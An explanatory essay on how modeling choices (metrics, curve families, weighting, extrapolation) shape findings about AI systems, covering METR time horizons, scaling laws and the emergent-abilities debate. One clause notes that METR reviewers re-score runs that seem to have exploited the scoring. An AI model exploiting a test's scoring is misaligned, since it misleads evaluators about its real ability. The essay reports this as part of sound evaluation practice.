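# How Modeling Assumptions Can Produce Findings About AI Systems

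## How a fitted curve turns test results into a finding

Curve fitting means choosing a family of curves and finding the one that lies closest to a set of data points. It is common in AI research because a single test shows only which tasks a system got right. Analysts fit curves to many test results to estimate how well a larger system would do, how large a system to build on a given budget, or how fast abilities are growing.

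That answer depends partly on the results and partly on the analyst's choices, and three disputes in the field are about how much the choices contributed. In the first, some abilities seemed to be absent in smaller AI systems and to emerge suddenly in larger ones, but critics argued that all-or-nothing scoring had produced the jump. In the second, two research teams fitted scaling laws, equations relating an AI system's performance to its size, training data or computing budget, and came away with different advice on how large a system to build. The third is about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The growth in time horizons appears exponential, but people disagree about what it measures and whether it will last.

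### From outputs to a headline

The chain starts with outputs, which are the text, code or actions an AI system produces when given a task. At this stage the analyst already has to decide which tools the system may use, how long it may run and how many attempts it gets. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes six independent runs per task on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human reviewers then check any run that seems to have exploited the scoring and can re-score it.

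A metric turns each output into a score. If an AI system gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right, an exact-match metric gives it 0, and a metric that measures the fraction of correct digits gives it 0.9.

The analyst next summarizes each system's scores, usually as an average, and has to decide how to weight the tasks. Test suites often contain families of similar tasks. An AI system that solves all twenty tasks in one family and fails the only task in another scores 95% if every task counts equally and 50% if every family does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. They ran their comparisons under three weightings because each measures something slightly different.

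The next step is to choose a functional form, which is the family of curves from which the fit will pick one. The family might be straight lines, power laws (y = a·x^b), or S-curves that rise and level off. The numbers that distinguish one curve from the others in its family are its parameters. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, a and b. AI researchers also use "parameters" for the adjustable numbers inside an AI system, as when they describe a system with billions of parameters. That count is the system's size and is unrelated to the number of parameters in the curve.

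Logarithmic axes can make a fitted curve's functional form easy to overlook. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential curve becomes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law becomes one when both axes are. Fitting a straight line on a log chart therefore means assuming a particular functional form.

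The analyst also has to define "closest." The most familiar criterion is least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the observed values and the curve. The analyst must still decide whether to apply it to the scores or to their logarithms. Suppose successive AI systems score 1, 2, 4 and 12 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst fits an exponential. Least squares on the scores gives a doubling time of about 0.70, because the large final score dominates the sum. Least squares on the logarithms, which is equivalent to fitting a straight line on a log chart, gives about 0.85. Extrapolated to time 8, the fit to the scores reaches about 1,700 and the fit to the logarithms about 625.

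For passes and fails, analysts more often use maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that would have made the observed results most probable. If an AI system passes seven runs out of ten and each run passes with probability p, the probability of that particular sequence of results is p^7·(1−p)^3. This is 0.0010 at p = 0.5 and peaks at 0.0022 at p = 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7. This formula assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be. In METR's data, a standard fit with independent runs implies that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on one task should be all passes or all fails, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. They call the independence assumption certainly wrong, but add that the fitted curves may still be sound.

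A fit's loss is the quantity it makes as small as possible, such as the sum of squares. A language system has a loss in a different sense, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. In many scaling studies, the AI systems' losses are the data, and the curve fitted to them has its own fitting loss.

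A specification is a complete set of these choices (data, score, functional form, fitting method and weights). Once the analyst has one, they can finally, with no extra work, read the curve at a point where there are no data.

### Measured, estimated and extrapolated

"This AI system passed 14 of these 20 tasks" is a measured result. It can be wrong if the scoring was faulty, but it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. It is still easy to mistake for a broader claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. Two AI systems may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population.

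A time horizon is estimated within the range of the data rather than observed directly. The analyst fits a curve to an AI system's passes and fails on tasks of many lengths, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Such an estimate ought to come with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions held. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's AI system Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample at random many times, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much the estimate varies. The note's author, who helped write the original time-horizon paper, had no idea whether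 the "true" value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

An extrapolated statement describes the curve beyond the range of the data. METR's March 2025 paper found that the best AI systems had horizons of around 50 minutes and that horizons were doubling about every seven months. It extended that trend to 2030, when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, about 200 times longer. METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold over the following nine months, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months.

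Confidence intervals give less protection here than readers tend to assume. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng point out that an interval usually widens away from the data, but its calculation assumes the functional form is right throughout. In their illustration, a straight line and a quadratic curve are indistinguishable where the data lie, but further out the quadratic falls outside the straight line's interval. A fitted line that adds $1,000 of income for one more year of education also adds $50,000 for fifty more years, and the calculation doesn't check whether such an extrapolation is reasonable.

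### Two curves through the same four points

Four invented scores are enough to show the problem: 1, 2, 4 and 8, at times 0, 1, 2 and 3. The exponential h = 2^t passes through all of them exactly. So, very nearly, does a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, with a ceiling of 40:

h = 40 / (1 + 39e^(−0.759t))

The ceiling of 40 is arbitrary. The logistic curve fits even better with a ceiling of 100, if 99 replaces 39 and 0.718 replaces 0.759.

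| Time | Score | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 40 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.01 |
| 8 | none | 256 | 37 | 76 |

The logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 stays within 5% of every score over the range of the data. At time 8, the exponential curve is seven times as high as the logistic curve.

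In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why this happens. Logistic growth follows the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small relative to L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, so early data give a good estimate of k but very little information about L. Some S-curves grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. For these, even unlimited perfect measurements from the exponential phase cannot show where the ceiling is.

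King and Zeng call the gap between 256 and 37 model dependence, which is the distance between the predictions of two plausible statistical models that fit about equally well where the data are plentiful. They prove that if x* is the center of the data, and the slopes of the two curves never exceed L₁ and L₂, the gap at a point x can be at most about (L₁ + L₂)·|x − x*|. The possible gap grows with distance from the data, and King and Zeng conclude that choosing more carefully among curves will not shrink it, though better data or better theory might.

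More data would help in the toy example, but not immediately. At time 4 the exponential gives 16 and the logistic curve with ceiling 40 gives 13.9; at time 5 they give 32 and 21. According to METR, the error bars on its horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. If the toy scores were that uncertain, the curves would be hard to tell apart until time 6, when they reach 64 and 28 and differ by more than a factor of two. Fits to METR's real data disagree in the same way. METR's exponential keeps rising, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data and gets a plateau in the near future.

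### When a conclusion is an artifact of the fit

A conclusion is an artifact of the fit if it disappears or changes materially when someone applies an equally defensible specification to the same data. In the toy example, "the score will pass 200 by time 8" is an artifact. All three curves show the score roughly doubling at each step up to time 3, so that conclusion is not an artifact. The label applies to individual conclusions, not to a whole dataset or method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times carried a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

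Swapping one assumption for another is a fair test only if the two are equally defensible, because a bad enough alternative can break any finding. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) asks analysts to sort their decisions before swapping anything. Sometimes there is good reason to expect the options to be equivalent, and then the swap is a fair test. Sometimes one option is better justified, and a different result from the worse one is weak evidence against the finding. Often nobody knows which case applies, and then the exercise is exploratory. One of the paper's examples is a study of teenagers' well-being that ran analyses on thousands of fragments of questionnaires. The full 25-item scale had a reliability (the share of its variation that is signal and not noise) of about 0.80, while a single item from it had a reliability of about 0.14, so a result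 that disappears when only that item is used has not failed a fair test. With five decisions that each have one better and one worse option, only 1 combination in 32 makes the better choice throughout.

A finding can be an artifact and still be true. If the process behind the four scores is exponential, 256 is the right answer. But the four scores give no reason to prefer 256 to 37, so anyone who asserts 256 needs other support for it.

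Some assumptions do have such support. An analyst can know before seeing any data that a straight line through rising accuracy scores must fail somewhere, because a percentage cannot exceed 100. Support can also come from testing predictions. Nguyen and Fithian fitted several specifications to four-fifths of the task families in METR's suite and scored each on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been held out. Their more flexible curves beat the baseline on all twelve scores. A result like that makes the flexible curves more defensible than the baseline for the tasks in the suite, and it weakens any conclusion that only the baseline supports.

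### Why honest analysts meet this problem

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions an analyst makes during a study, such as which observations to drop or when to stop collecting data. They attributed the resulting false positives to ambiguity and the desire for a result, not to malice. They simulated experiments on pure noise, where a test at the usual threshold should find a false effect 5% of the time. Four common choices (two outcome measures to choose from, extra participants after a first look, an optional adjustment for gender, an optional third condition) each raised that rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 61%. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis,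 because different data would have led the same researcher to a different and equally reasonable one. For example, a researcher who sees scores rise steeply might switch to a log axis and fit a straight line, but would have fitted an S-curve if the scores had flattened. Gelman and Loken came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking" because people who know they tried only one analysis conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

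How much results can vary across reasonable choices depends on the data. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) treated 3,072 combinations of choices as reasonable and reran one published study under each. Six combinations reproduced the original result on all four outcomes. In about a third, at least one trend ran in the opposite direction, and in another third, at least one fit failed. The original study's chance of being right is not six in 3,072, because the combinations may not be equally well justified. But someone who read only the original study could not have known that other reasonable choices might reverse a trend.

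## Sudden abilities produced by all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that some abilities of language systems appear suddenly as the systems get larger. It called an ability emergent if smaller systems don't have it and larger ones do. On a chart of performance against scale, the scores stay close to chance up to some threshold and then climb well above chance. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller systems.

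A prominent example was the arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language systems. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at every size below 68 billion. Similarly, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, systems with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while systems with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The threshold depended on the system as well as the task. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not.

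Another case suggested that a larger model might succeed where the largest available one had failed. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. If useful abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, dangerous ones might too, which is why the claim mattered for AI safety.

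Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact-match scoring could make steady improvement look like emergence. They re-examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small systems whose scores were no better than chance. They still thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no half-right answers, and persisted on three other tasks under metrics that give partial credit.

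### From errors per token to whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain much more than that. Their argument starts from the loss. A language system writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The average loss per token tends to fall smoothly as systems grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

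loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

If a model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), so p = e^(−loss). As N grows, the loss shrinks towards 0 and p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose the right answer is L tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting every token right, as exact match requires, is p multiplied by itself L times:

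exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance instead counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the system's answer into the right one. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is:

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same progress.

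| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the expected number of wrong tokens by 1.5, as does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, but exact match rises by 3 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, exact match is about 1% at p = 0.8 and 36% at p = 0.95.

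The curve p^L has no break, but it looks like a jump because it stays near zero for so long and because the published charts had few points. In the data that Wei and colleagues used, DeepMind's Gopher family had no models between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise across that gap would have looked abrupt.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent. A model that drops a carry in an addition may get several digits wrong at once, and this clustering makes fully correct answers more common than p^L implies. They use the formula to explain the shape of the curve, which doesn't require exact scores.

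All-or-nothing scoring can also produce an artificial jump on multiple-choice questions, even though they have no half-right answers. The explanation is different, because there may be only one token to get right. The usual scoring gives 1 if the system puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options, and three successively larger systems put probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51 on the correct one. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, falls from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

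The partial-credit metrics are also weaker evidence than they seem. BLEU, for example, compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words with a reference answer and takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

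### Three tests of the argument

To test the argument on arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues queried the four GPT-3 systems that OpenAI then offered, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. This is their cleanest evidence, because only the scoring changed. But they tested only four sizes, and the largest system was 26 times the size of the next one. The results show improvement at each step but can't rule out an abrupt change in the rate of improvement somewhere in that gap.

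Another experiment kept exact-match scoring but added more test problems. With enough problems, even the smallest system did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Many of the other systems with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They used an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance across sizes by the typical change between neighboring sizes. A high score means a few steps account for most of the rise. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Only 4 of the 39 metrics appeared in it, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities.

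Counts like these would look much the same if those two metrics were the most widely used. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, and that the lack of jumps under the others is informative. They also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. When they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared.

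The survey raised a separate worry about selection. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of AI systems, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million). A few could look like jumps by chance.

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They chose image systems because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities in them. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed, for some cutoffs, to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit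 only for classifying every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a convincing jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language system.

### When a small ability looks like none

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success rate that it can detect. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the possible scores are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. An AI system with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 0.998^100, or about 82%, chance of scoring zero on this test. A system with a true rate of 1% would still score zero 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. The test would need about 1,500 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success at a true rate of 0.2%.

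Exact match makes this problem much more common because it turns moderate error rates into tiny success rates. An AI system that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 29% of the time has an exact-match rate of about 0.2%. One that picks digits at random gets each right 10% of the time and has an exact-match rate of 0.001%. The better system gets almost three times as many digits right, but both will probably score zero on a 100-question test. A finer metric would reveal the difference, and so would a much longer test scored by exact match, as the extra arithmetic problems did for GPT-3.

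Low resolution can explain only the flat part of the curve. The steep part remains even when the test is long enough, because exact match rises quickly once p is high.

### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Allowing many attempts at each existing question raises the resolution and costs less than writing thousands of new questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind called PassUntil. The AI system generates randomly sampled answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is as small as 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 1,000, the estimate is 0.2%. A cap of around 100,000 attempts ends the process on questions the system almost never answers correctly. The resolution would be infinite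 only with unlimited computing power.

The estimate r/K is the maximum-likelihood one, but with r this small it is too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. At a true rate of 0.2%, the average estimate is about twice the true rate when r is 2 and about six times when r is 1. Averaging over more questions does not remove this bias.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of AI systems, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that success rates as low as about one in 100,000 improved steadily with size. They fitted this curve:

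success rate ≈ e^(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are positive

This is the p^L formula again, with L absorbed into the constant c. They fitted it separately for each question, using the systems with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and used the loss on the correct answers to help with the hardest questions. They then predicted how the 2.4-billion-parameter system would do.

| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate | Relative error |
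|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (first series) | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs (second series) | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Understanding dates (second series) | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji (second series) | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four. The extrapolation is also short, since the target system was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit. The film task is still a striking case. Researchers had often cited it as an example of emergence, and a system with a success rate of 0.26% would usually score zero on a 100-question test. PassUntil could measure that rate and predict it in advance to within a fifth of the correct value.

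The method works only where random guessing almost never succeeds. A guesser gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, and noise from guessing can hide small improvements. Even on the film task, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "it", because a random answer might match them. On five of the eight tasks in another BIG-Bench set, success rates improved smoothly but faster than the formula implies. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would bend the curve in the opposite direction, so the need to get several steps right can't explain the acceleration.

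A later paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), predicts the chance of at least one success in up to 1,000 attempts using fewer samples. Common estimators diverged from the rates measured with 10,000 samples per problem, and a method that allocated samples adaptively came closer.

### Which score should count

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei replied to the Stanford paper that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, the score people care about. This seems right as a point about usefulness, since someone who needs a sum gets little from four correct digits out of five. Edit distance is also an odd way to measure numerical error, because it treats 376 and 978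 as equally close to 378.

For forecasting, though, edit distance is at least as defensible as exact match, because it distinguishes between small systems that all score zero on exact match. In the GPT-3 tests, the finding that only the large system can reliably do this sum holds under both metrics, but the finding that the small systems showed no sign of progress towards it is an artifact of exact match.

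It is less clear whether a forecaster could have used those signs. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. For exact match, a forecaster can at least predict p and raise it to the power L. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers and six others, examined the problem using five families of AI systems and twelve benchmarks. For each question on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, the researchers calculated how strongly the probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute. The correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the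 answer options, the share fell to about 40%.

However, a larger AI system may also give more probability to wrong options. Suppose a small system gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the only alternative 0.01, while a larger system gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct option has doubled, but the answer has gone from right to wrong. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. This qualifies the 2023 result, in which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, because a metric can make a curve look smooth without making individual questions predictable.

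The 2023 paper's May preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, which the published version softened to "possibly responsible for some". Both versions say they have not shown that emergent abilities are impossible in language systems. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article publicizing the work from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further and told readers not to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence". Rescoring arithmetic and a few benchmark tasks can't support a conclusion that broad. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that metric choice explains only some reported jumps, since some sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

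Researchers now use the same reasoning to forecast accuracy. The logarithm of p^L is −L(N/c)^α, so if the argument holds, the logarithm of accuracy should follow a power law. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a relationship with training budget on several popular benchmarks, for AI systems with up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of training data to size. This direct fit extrapolated better than the usual procedure of predicting the loss and then predicting accuracy from the loss.

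Small AI systems may all have indistinguishable accuracy on hard reasoning tasks. For such tasks, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) measures how well each system predicts the tokens of an expert's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 systems on benchmarks not used to build the ranking. The average rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For loss on ordinary web text, which falls very smoothly with scale, the correlation was only 0.36.

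## Jumps that remain under a smooth metric

The objection that only the right answer counts applies well beyond arithmetic. For example, a nearly correct program may not run. Wei adds in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that any rule for awarding partial credit would be arbitrary.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares an all-or-nothing score to a hurdle. The height an athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply over a short period. The post adds that many real tasks require a long series of correct steps, and that people may not know how to break a task into steps until an AI system has solved it. Researchers could score addition digit by digit because everyone knows how addition works. For finding a proof or a software flaw, they might work out a suitable smooth metric only after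 a system has succeeded, too late to give any warning.

The success rate a system needs to be useful depends on the user, though. An AI system that solves a task 1% of the time is useless to someone who must rely on its first answer. Someone who can easily check answers could let it try 300 times and, if the attempts are independent, would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The practical threshold is real, but it depends partly on how people use the system, and it can exist even if the system itself improves steadily.

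### Scores that stay at chance until the loss falls

Jumps in continuous scores are a bigger problem for the metric explanation. Wei gives the example of transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains other such cases.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They then plotted the models' scores on 12 tasks against pre-training loss, the average loss on the text a model is learning to predict.

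On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, no system did better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which scores gradually climbed. MMLU's 14,042 questions were enough to detect earlier progress, since an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points.

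Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer had the same flat stretch and started rising at the same point. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The version they used adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each of the four options and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A system that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the system has stopped being overconfident.

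This also weakens the 2023 finding that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the Stanford team divided each score by the number of answer options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest system did better. The smooth curve would then mostly show small systems improving while still doing no better than guessing.

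However, Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only for the two exams. They scored the math problems by exact match throughout, so those scores may have stayed flat because a model had to get every step right. The results also show a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since scores climbed gradually once they began to rise.

Du and colleagues had a good reason to choose pre-training loss as the horizontal axis. Systems of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they fell on different curves when plotted against compute. But loss depends on the training text and on how the system divides text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 isn't a threshold that other developers can look for in their own systems.

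The choice of axis also affects how steep a rise looks. Suppose, for illustration, that loss depends on the number of parameters, N, as follows:

loss = 1.7 + (N₀/N)^0.3, where N₀ is a constant

Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 then requires about doubling the number of parameters, while lowering it from 1.9 to 1.8 requires multiplying the number by ten. An ability that improves at a constant rate as the loss falls would therefore seem to improve quickly and then slowly when plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis. The flat stretch would remain whether the ability is plotted against loss or size, because changing the horizontal axis only moves points sideways.

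### Training runs that split into two groups

Du and colleagues trained one system for each combination of size and amount of data, which is normal because training is expensive. But training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines the system's starting parameter values and the order in which it sees its training data. Two systems that differ only in their seeds usually end up with similar losses but may have different abilities.

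Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating runs that had learned to handle longer numbers from those that had not.

When results split like this, the choice of average can create or hide a jump. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 95%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily over four sizes.

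| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Mean score | 23% | 41% | 59% | 77% |
| Median score | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

The mean rises smoothly, although no run scores near 41% or 59%. The median jumps 90 points between sizes 2 and 3, but the chance of success rises no faster there than elsewhere. A researcher who trains one system per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the three steps, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger system fail where a smaller one succeeded.

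Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in their addition results. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. On a counting task, the mean fell and then recovered as the systems got wider, because the share of successful runs dipped. This made some larger systems look worse at counting, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

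Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously. The runs still split into two clusters, so the clusters aren't a product of exact-match scoring.

Similar splits appeared in language tasks. In one experiment, small systems learned to turn statements into questions. The test showed whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule or a simpler one that gives wrong answers on complex sentences. Runs with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while most runs with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. A mean of 70% could come from either pattern.

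Training a large system 80 times was too expensive, so for MMLU they took an existing system, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final attention and output layers to random values, and continued training it, repeating this with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some runs scored close to 0% and others scored 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. This is weaker evidence about full training runs. The low-scoring and high-scoring runs also differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Learning the format can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because scores on reading-comprehension questions in a similar format improved from the start.

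Some size thresholds seem to be real. On the counting task, one-layer systems never managed sequences longer than those they had trained on, however wide they were. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once the systems were large enough, but most runs failed until the systems were considerably larger. So a developer who trains one system and finds it lacks an ability can't conclude that systems of that size are too small to have it.

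### From a predictable likelihood to an unpredictable score

The metric explanation suggested that abilities would be easier to forecast once researchers chose smoother scores. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in 2024 by following multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation:

1. The starting point is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the correct option.
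2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. This doesn't change which systems rank above which, so the rank correlation with training compute stays the same.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options gives the correct option's share. On ARC Challenge, this is the step that caused the large drop in correlation.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise, which weakens the correlation further.

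Dividing by the total makes prediction so much harder because the total includes the probabilities of the wrong options, which may also rise as systems grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would therefore often not show whether the system will answer correctly.

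Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this. Errors in a forecast of total probability might cancel out, but accuracy on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately, but don't know whether such forecasts would remain accurate at larger scales.

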